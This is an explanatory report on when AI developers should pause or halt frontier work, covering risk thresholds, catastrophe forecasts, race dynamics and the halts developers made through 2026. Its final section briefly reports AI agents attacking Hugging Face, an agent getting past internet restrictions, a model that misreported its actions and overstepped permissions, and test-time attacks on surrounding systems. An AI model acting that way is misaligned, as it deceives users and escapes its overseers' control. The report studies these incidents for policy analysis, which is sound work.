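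Many people would also reject the 75% starting risk. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk shrinks L, which raises the halt threshold. But it has little effect on the share of the danger that a halt removes, because in this model safety research cuts large and small hazards by the same proportion. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on e if they had evidence about safety research.

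A developer can also expand safety research without halting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking the extra computing power from customers, so that it delays no new capability. In the same scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a milder assumption. Customers lose about two months' worth of service over the 18 months. The case for a halt then depends on how much further it would reduce the probability of catastrophe, as the case for a full halt did when limited release was available.

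### Limiting both the risk and the delay

People who propose slowing AI development usually promise to keep the danger below some level without letting the delay help a rival overtake. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both. In the scenario, the limit on the combined danger from three companies is a little under 5% a month, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model at the end of the period would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, because 20 times the computing power makes research only 2.7 times as fast. The whole job would therefore take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research were only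 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the job would take all 30 months. If it were any less productive, no plan could keep both promises.

This limit is generous, since it leaves no computing power for building the stronger model. Gan also describes a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same research takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The probability of catastrophe drops to 8% at that level of productivity, but customers get no service until month 30. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

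If safety research is less productive than assumed, the regulator can't keep both its ceiling on danger and its 12-month limit on delay. Staying under the ceiling would take a delay of 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Ending the delay at 12 months would mean accepting more danger. A developer that announces a halt with a fixed end date has in effect promised to limit the delay, so it can't also promise that the model will be safe when the halt ends.

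### When a later pause is better

Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when progress is fastest. If so, it might be best to save the pause for those months. The AI Futures Project favors a late pause because moving too quickly is riskier then and smarter AI systems could help with safety research.

In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces the cumulative hazard by roughly

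(share of later hazard removed by a month of research) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still for a month)

At the start, the net benefit of a month's pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It shrinks as development goes on, because the idle model becomes more dangerous and less of the danger remains ahead. With the usual amount of safety research, a month's pause does more harm than good after month 15.9. An early pause is best in this version because knowledge gained from weak models keeps its full value for strong ones.

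Gan then relaxes this assumption. In the table below, the laboratory pauses for 12 months and moves the computing power meant for stronger models to safety research.

| Safety research at the end of the period, compared with the start | Early knowledge that is still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in probability from pausing at once | Fall from pausing in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
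| Equally productive | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting clearly helps only when stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also go out of date. Even then the gain is about 3 points, so choosing the wrong month matters much less than doing no useful research during the pause.

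A ceiling on monthly danger can shift the best date further. Under the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling of about 15% a month, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Twelve months of research done earlier would not protect the final models well enough, and a later pause would begin after the danger had passed the ceiling.

### A rival four months behind

A halt by the leading AI developers can also slow their followers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using American methods.

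Suppose a developer fears that its finished model would help criminals break into computer systems. If the fear is justified, releasing the model does 100 units of harm, spread evenly over 36 months, after which software makers will have fixed the weaknesses. A year's halt to build safeguards does 1 unit of harm and would prevent all 100 if nobody else could build such a model. The table shows what happens when a rival can build one too.

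| What others do | Share of the harm prevented | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can build the model | 100% | 1% |
| A rival publishes an equal model after 4 months | 11% | 9% |
| The same, but software makers use the 4 months to cut all later harm by 30% | 38% | 2.6% |
| The rival relied on the developer's models and needs 12 months | 33% | 3% |
| The rival also waits for safeguards | 100% | 1% |

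The second row works like the earlier example of a rival that publishes 100 days later, so the halt prevents only the first 4 of 36 months of harm. If falling behind also doubles the cost of the halt, the threshold is 18%.

The third row has the same four-month lag, but the threshold falls to 2.6% because the defenders' repairs last and protect against the rival's model as well as the developer's. A developer with a short lead should therefore prefer work that helps everyone, such as fixing software or publishing safety methods, over safeguards that protect only its own product.

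### Why companies may go ahead at an expected loss

The harm in this example depends on when a dangerous model appears. If a catastrophe would hit everyone, a company that expects its rival to go ahead may see no point in waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyses a race between two companies in which the first to deploy a very powerful AI takes the whole prize, but both suffer the disaster if the AI turns out to be unsafe.

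Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each company loses D in a disaster. The company that deploys first expects a payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 10 − 0.5 × D, and the other company expects −0.5 × D.

| | Disaster costs each company 300 | Disaster costs each company 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −110 | −1,460 |
| Let the rival deploy | −150 | −1,500 |

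Deploying first is better by 40 in both columns, although its expected loss is large. The size of the disaster makes no difference because the company expects to suffer it either way. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 320 when D is 300, and widens as the disaster gets worse. A company in this position sees no benefit from halting, however strong the evidence of danger.

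The result assumes that the rival will deploy just as soon and just as carelessly if the company waits. If the rival instead feels less pressure and takes more time, raising its chance of being safe from 50% to 60%, the company's expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × D, and waiting is better whenever D is more than 400. If the company thinks its rival is less careful than itself, a larger D favors deploying first. With a rival whose AI has only a 40% chance of being safe, deploying first is better by 40 + 0.1 × D, so the worse the company expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger its reason to race.

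Tan cites a contrary result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can hold back if the expected harm exceeds the gain from being first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The 2026 delays by OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies in a race sometimes stop without an agreement. But those delays lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if a halt meant losing the race.

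Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses and proposes changing the payoffs. A company could be required to deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the company as careful as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice D. No company could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. The winner could instead share the prize with the loser, who would need about 48% of it in the example with D at 300. Letting rivals inspect each other's progress would calm the race while both were far from finishing, but near the end the one behind might rush.

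### How much one laboratory can do

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the 75% scenario to three equal laboratories. Each causes a third of the danger and competes for a prize that is more likely to go to whoever finishes early. A laboratory considering a one-month delay counts only a third of the safety benefit and loses some of its chance at the prize. It will accept the delay only if the month cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If all three had to move at the same speed, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough, because none would lose ground.

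| Who slows down | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, by as much as suits them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

If one laboratory removed its entire third of the danger and the others carried on as before, the probability would still be about 60%. A halt by one of three equal laboratories is therefore at most about 20% effective, unless the others respond. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one laboratory draws no response, and a large one makes the others slow down partly. With other prizes, rivals may speed up.

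Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed 18 months. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, not that real companies are racing that hard. In the model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed of the joint rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

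Rules that cover only safety have less effect. If regulators required all three laboratories to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, each would use more of the remainder to race, and the probability would fall only to about 54%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model the race continues.

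### Whom withholding delays

A developer that withholds a model's weights hopes to delay attackers, but it also delays defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a government agency or a wealthy criminal group may steal the weights, train an imitation or use a comparable foreign model. The volunteers who maintain widely used software may have none of these options.

In Commey's illustrative case, skilled attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing the weights at the start would therefore give more new ability to defenders than to skilled attackers by that date. If attackers took five years on average and defenders eight months, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders would still lack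 a substitute after a year, and withholding the weights would mainly delay attackers.

Even when skilled attackers find substitutes faster, publication may do more harm than good, because it permanently gives the model's full ability to people with little money or skill, who may never find a substitute. Commey's simulations compare four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Publishing the weights with removable safeguards is best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31%, keeping the model on controlled servers in 18%, and publishing it almost without restrictions in 7%. The share for controlled servers falls to 8% if the ranges of the assumptions are narrower and rises to 32% if they are wider. These percentages are shares of the sets of assumptions Commey tried, not probabilities that a policy is right.

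How much early access helps defenders depends on how quickly they can use it. If selected defenders need about five months on average to put the model to work and attackers need 13 months to find a substitute, a one-year head start lets defenders act first about 70% of the time. If attackers need only four months, that falls to about 45%, and a longer head start would hardly help. When a developer's rivals publish equal models every few months, a halt does little for defenders who can't act quickly.

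### Halting alone or together

Because of rivals, a developer with a four-month lead whose halt would be 11% effective should require much stronger evidence before it halts alone. The same figures show how much more a joint halt would achieve, so the two conclusions are compatible, although people often present them as opposites.

Suppose the probability that the model is dangerous is 5%. In the example of the criminals, a halt by one developer prevents an expected 0.05 × 11, or about 0.6, units of harm and costs 1, so it isn't worthwhile. A joint halt prevents an expected 5 units and costs 2 if the rival's costs are the same, so it is worthwhile. A developer can therefore consistently refuse to halt alone while asking for an agreement, although it could also use this argument as an excuse.

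A developer might also halt first in the hope that its rival will follow. In this example, if we also count the rival's costs, halting alone is the better choice once the chance that the rival follows is above about 13%. The developer can raise that chance by saying publicly what worries it, what evidence it has and what would make it resume.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Such an agreement would need reliable inspection of data centres, and each government would have to trust the inspectors. It could also leave a large stock of unused chips. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use them all at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had stopped.

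## Does the reasoning hold when the numbers are guesses?

Gan's results start from the AI Futures Project's 75%, which the group offered only as an example. Every halt threshold calculated so far could face a similar objection. The developer knows neither the probability of the hazard nor the loss it would cause, so using the formula c / (eL) seems to mean comparing one guess with another.

### Averaging forecasts that disagree

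Suppose three specialists put the probability of a hazard at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the developer has no reason to trust one more than another. A halt again costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, so the halt threshold is 1%. If each specialist has a one in three chance of being right, the expected loss from continuing is

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 × 100 = 3.7

This is more than the cost of a halt, so the developer should halt. The decision would be the same if all three specialists agreed on 3.7%, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. In a one-off choice, only the average forecast matters, however far apart the forecasts are.

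High forecasts influence the average most. Without the 10% forecast, the average would be 0.55% and the developer should continue. But halting can be justified even if the developer thinks the highest forecast is probably wrong. If it had only the 0.1% and 10% forecasts, it should halt if it gave the 10% forecast more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

Disagreement does matter when the developer can learn. Suppose the three figures are chances of disaster at each release, and the developer releases a series of similar models. Each uneventful release makes the low forecasts more credible, and after 23 of them the average, weighted by credibility, falls below 1%. If all three specialists had been certain of 3.7%, the developer would have learned nothing from the same releases. The lower average applies to later models only if they are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

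The loss may be uncertain too, and people who think a disaster is likely often expect a larger loss. Suppose the specialists put the loss at 10, 100 and 1,000, in the same order as before. Their expected losses are then 0.01, 1 and 100, which average about 34. Multiplying the average probability by the average loss gives only about 14, so the developer should multiply each specialist's probability by that specialist's loss before averaging.

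### How far apart the forecasts are

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 10% for a different wording of the question.

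The group ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The answers also varied widely, from 1% at the 25th percentile to 25% at the 75th, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

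Other groups have asked about different events.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 11 forecasters, September 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
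| 272 experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses by 2030, for each of 24 AI risks | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The 25% comes from Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records, whose individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, and its figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For 2030, the same experts gave 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The last row, from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looks the most alarming mainly because it defines a catastrophe as something far less severe.

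Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

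*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the survey question. The models are not independent judges, so their apparent agreement adds little evidence.

The method of combining forecasts also changes the result. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the n remaining odds together and taking the nth root. Applied to all three specialists' forecasts, the geometric mean gives about 1%, compared with 3.7% for the plain average. The geometric mean suits forecasters who have seen the same evidence and differ mostly by random error, while the plain average suits a developer who thinks one of the three is right but cannot tell which.

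A developer needs the probability that one particular model is dangerous, and none of these figures is that probability. If a 10% risk of extinction came equally from 50 future models, each would add about 0.2%. Even that is far above the threshold for so large a loss.

### When the loss has no clear limit

The $200 million pause in the earlier example had a threshold of 1% because the loss was $20 billion. If the loss is instead the death of all 8 billion people, valued at $10 million each, it comes to $80 quadrillion and the threshold drops to 1 in 400 million. No safety team could be sure that a new model's risk is below that, so the developer would have to halt every time. If the loss also includes all the people who might ever live, almost any scenario for the end of the world justifies a halt.

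The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem for climate policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have limited observations, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. This uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail", in which the probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. Because welfare in his model also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. Limiting how bad an outcome can be makes the loss finite, but its size then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

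The table shows why the speed of the fall matters. The loss in each row, in units of the halt's cost, is ten times the loss in the row above.

| Loss | Probability, if it falls 20-fold per row | Expected loss added | Probability, if it falls 5-fold per row | Expected loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025% | 0.25 | 0.04% | 4 |
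| 100,000 | 0.000125% | 0.125 | 0.008% | 8 |

If the probability falls 20-fold with each row, the total never exceeds 2, however many rows are added. If it falls only 5-fold, the total grows without limit, and the least likely disasters determine the result. Nobody has the data to tell which rate applies to losses that have never happened.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special assumptions about preferences and the tail of the probability distribution. If near-zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should give up almost everything to remove the slightest chance of it from any cause, including an asteroid, and nobody accepts that. He also stressed that people can learn and change course before a catastrophe is complete. This second argument is much stronger for an AI model on the developer's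 servers than for published weights, which cannot be recalled.

Philosophers know a more extreme version as "Pascal's mugging", a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined in 2007. A mugger without a weapon asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. The passer-by doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promise until even a one in a quadrillion chance that he will pay makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, someone could tell an AI company that its next training run will destroy a trillion trillion future lives.

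### Dangers on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids everything. The strong form requires regulators to act against any possible serious harm, even without proof. But regulation can cause harm too, so the principle also forbids regulation. Strict drug testing, for example, protects patients from unsafe medicines but deprives others of medicines that would have helped them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

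A halt also has remote dangers. A less careful rival might take the lead, or a pandemic might arrive before the AI that would have produced a vaccine. Anyone who says "we can't rule out a catastrophe, so we must halt" has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't forbid halting. Sunstein's objection does not defeat a comparison of expected losses, because that comparison counts the dangers of both choices. He later defended a narrower principle of precaution against catastrophes, provided regulators consider the effects of the precautions themselves.

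### Keeping remote dangers in proportion

One reply to the mugger is to cap how large a loss can be. A cap deals with the mugger's trillion trillion lives, but it does little about extinction. Raising the threshold for the $200 million pause to 1 in 10,000 would require a cap of $2 trillion, or $250 for each person alive. A cap low enough to prevent constant halts would treat the death of everyone as no worse than the death of 200,000 people, with each life valued at $10 million.

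A developer could also ignore any hazard below a minimum probability, such as 1 in 1,000. That makes decisions manageable, but small risks add up. A thousand steps that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 have a combined risk of about 9.5%, even though each one falls below the minimum. The developer would have to apply the minimum to the whole series of steps, and would still need a reason for choosing 1 in 1,000.

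A requirement for a plausible mechanism is easier to defend. The person raising the alarm must describe, in steps that someone could check, how the model would cause the harm. Bayes' rule supports this. The mugger would make the same promise whether or not it was true, so the promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. A test in which a model helps novices grow a virus has a higher ratio. However, people may not understand a new hazard until it causes harm. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the mechanism became clear only later. A developer can reduce this problem by accepting an incomplete mechanism as grounds for a short halt or further tests.

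When there is no evidence that either continuing or halting is dangerous, it helps to count the remote dangers of both. Let p be the probability of extinction if the developer continues and q the probability if it halts. A halt is worthwhile when (p − q) × L exceeds c, where L is the loss from extinction. If L is a million times c, a difference of just over one in a million is enough. If p and q are both guesses of around one in a million, nobody can tell which is larger, so they give no reason to halt or to continue. If tests put p at 5% and q is about 0.1%, the case for halting is clear. This approach can lead a developer to dismiss a real danger because someone has invented an opposite one, so the developer should apply the same standard of evidence to both.

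### Choosing by the worst forecast

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities instead of averaging them, works out each option's expected value under the probability least favourable to it, and picks the option for which that value is highest. This can explain why many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when the average odds are the same.

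When forecasts range from 0.1% to 10%, the rule uses the highest, which gives continuing an expected loss of 10. Halting has a loss of 1, so the rule favours halting. Adding ten specialists who say 0.01% would not change this, but it would lower the plain average to about 0.9% and reverse a decision based on that average. Whoever chooses which forecasts to include therefore has great power over the outcome.

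The rule doesn't always favour caution either. Suppose a halt might let a careless rival take the lead, with a probability between 0% and 20% that this causes a loss of 100. The worst expected loss is then 21 from halting and 10 from continuing, so under the rule the developer should continue. Sunstein's objection applies here again, because the choice depends on the worst danger imagined.

Worst-case planning also takes more service from customers than planning with better information. Gan requires a regulator's guarantee to hold even at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator cannot rule out. One plan that meets this requirement takes away 13% of five years' worth of service. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan assumes, a plan of the same general kind could take away as little as 4.1%.

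### Estimates from people with something to gain

The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Suppose they unintentionally halve their estimate of the hazard's probability and double their estimate of the halt's cost. With c = 1 and L = 100, they would halt only when the true probability was above 4%, four times the correct threshold. Each estimate might still look reasonable to an outsider.

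Hubinger's figure was higher than most of the panel's, so employees don't always play down the danger. He gave it in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of playing down the power of what they are building. The numbers that staff give in public may therefore differ from those the company uses to make decisions.

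People can also be biased towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts' survey and reports the complaint that worry about speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already does. It also discusses effective altruism, a movement that uses resources to do the most good and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Samotsvety measured part of this effect. Its five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining gave 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group. Self-selection can have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to a Harvard event about AI risk gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question.

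A developer can deal with both biases by asking people who gain nothing from either answer, and by recording the estimates before the test results arrive. It should not discard estimates from people with a stake in the answer, since they may have the best information.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even unbiased estimates can lead to too many irreversible steps. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who could each take a step that affects everyone, and who all want only the common good. If each acts on their own judgment, someone takes the step more often than is best, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much.

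Suppose five developers each have a similar model whose weights they could publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

| Who can publish | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| One developer | 16% |
| Five developers, each deciding alone | 58% |
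| Ten developers, each deciding alone | 82% |
| Five developers, by majority vote | 3% |

Without a vote, the five developers could each raise their standard and publish only if they estimate the value at more than about 0.8. That brings the chance of a harmful publication back to 16%. If publication would instead do net good of 1, someone would still publish 98% of the time, so the higher standard would rarely prevent it. These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote won't correct it.

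*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a "principle of conformity" to discourage lone decisions. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that the paper concedes the historical record does not support this principle. That is a serious objection for ordinary decisions, since people who acted without permission have often done good. It is weaker for steps that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to record the bad cases.

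The same arithmetic can also lead to unnecessary halts. If five regulators can each block a release that would do net good of 1, at least one will wrongly object 58% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent suits steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, because the developer can still publish later if an objection was mistaken. For a model that the developer can withdraw, a majority vote is probably better.

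### Which conclusions depend on the guesses

A developer can test a conclusion by recalculating it with the lowest and highest plausible numbers. The 50% standard fails this test for most dangerous models. If the hazard would cause at least 100 times as much loss as a halt, and the halt would prevent at least a tenth of the hazard's loss, the threshold is at most 10%.

The next table multiplies the probability, the halt's effectiveness and the loss to get the expected loss that a halt prevents per unit of its cost. Halting is better when the result is above 1. The ranges are illustrative.

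| Decision | Probability | Halt effectiveness | Loss, as a multiple of the halt's cost | Result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights that no rival can match | 1–20% | 50–100% | 1,000–10,000 | 5 to 2,000 | Halt |
| Offer a model that the developer can withdraw within a month, with no harm afterwards | 1–20% | 50–100% | 1.3–4 | 0.007 to 0.8 | Continue |
| Release a model when a rival is four months behind | 1–20% | 10–40% | 100–1,000 | 0.1 to 80 | Unclear |

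The first two answers hold across a 20-fold range of probabilities. The first would become uncertain if the loss could be less than 200 times the cost of the halt, and the second would if some customers could do lasting harm within days. In the third row, knowing exactly where the probability of a catastrophe falls between 1% and 5% would not settle the answer. Evidence that the probability is at least 10% would raise the lowest result from 0.1 to 1, the break-even point. If the developer counts only its own costs, an agreement under which the rival also halts would do the same by raising the halt's effectiveness to 100%.

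## What thresholds have AI developers applied in practice?

No leading AI developer has published a hazard probability at which it will halt work. Finding out how much evidence developers have required means checking each announcement for what the company knew, what it held back and what would let the work resume. Many announcements describe new safeguards on work that went ahead. Readers can learn little about a halt threshold from those decisions, because a company gives up much less by adding a safeguard than by halting.

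### Safeguards added because of a doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which guard against theft of the weights and against use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required these protections for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections because it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It did not delay the release, and customers got the model with the filters switched on.

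OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser. The company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks, has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In December 2025 it announced that it was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution.

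As with the limited release in the weapons example, a partial measure with few drawbacks is worth taking even at a very low probability of harm, and it raises the probability needed to justify a full halt. A developer can therefore add safeguards at the slightest doubt about safety and still want fairly strong evidence before stopping work.

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also warned customers that the checks on its Astra model would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

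### "Cannot rule out" at the Critical level

The same doubt had larger consequences in August 2026, because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of tests and expert opinion had left it unable to rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security standards. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to new environments first.

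By 1 September OpenAI was no longer in doubt, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have been trained on those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

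The evidence of a dangerous ability had become far stronger in 25 days, yet OpenAI was resuming work and preparing a release. This was consistent because OpenAI required better safeguards before resuming, not proof that the model lacked the ability. The probability that mattered at release was that of someone getting past those safeguards or the model misbehaving on its own.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only protection and the attempts were independent, an attacker with five tries would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 93% chance against Sol. Other software also screens conversations, so the real chances should be lower. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted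 an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not say how low the probability would have to be.

### Work that stopped

The next table lists decisions that stopped or postponed something.

| Date | What the developer held back | What it knew | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
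| July 2025 | OpenAI: publication of an open-weight model | It had not finished reviewing high-risk areas | Under four weeks | More safety tests |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: internal work on Astra below the new security standards | It could not rule out a Critical ability | Varied by task | Meeting the standards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
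| September 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal running of frontier models | An agent had got past its internet restrictions | 11 days | Stronger containment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and overstepped its permissions | For good | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Its tools for detecting misuse were too weak | No fixed end | Better tools |
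| November 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next models | No incident had occurred | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security and alignment |

In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely delayed the launch of its open-weight model. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* attributes the delay to the fact that weights cannot be retracted once published. It was the second delay in four weeks, and OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025.

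The September 2026 pause began in the last full week of that month and, by the Tribune's figure of 11 days, ended in early October. OpenAI's earlier response to Hugging Face included one permanent step. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the attack.

OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, although releasing it would not have been the kind of catastrophe that the Critical rating covers. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and that it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have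 served users well. OpenAI gave up little by skipping a version, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. A developer can reasonably halt on modest evidence of moderate harm when it loses so little by halting.

OpenAI stopped training in both August and September after its agents had done something alarming. By contrast, Lotz reports, Amodei stressed that Anthropic's delay was proactive and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. That model does not exist yet, so no test can show how dangerous it is. But the earlier example of theft showed that a company with weak security can have good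 reason to wait before training, even if it never intends to release the model.

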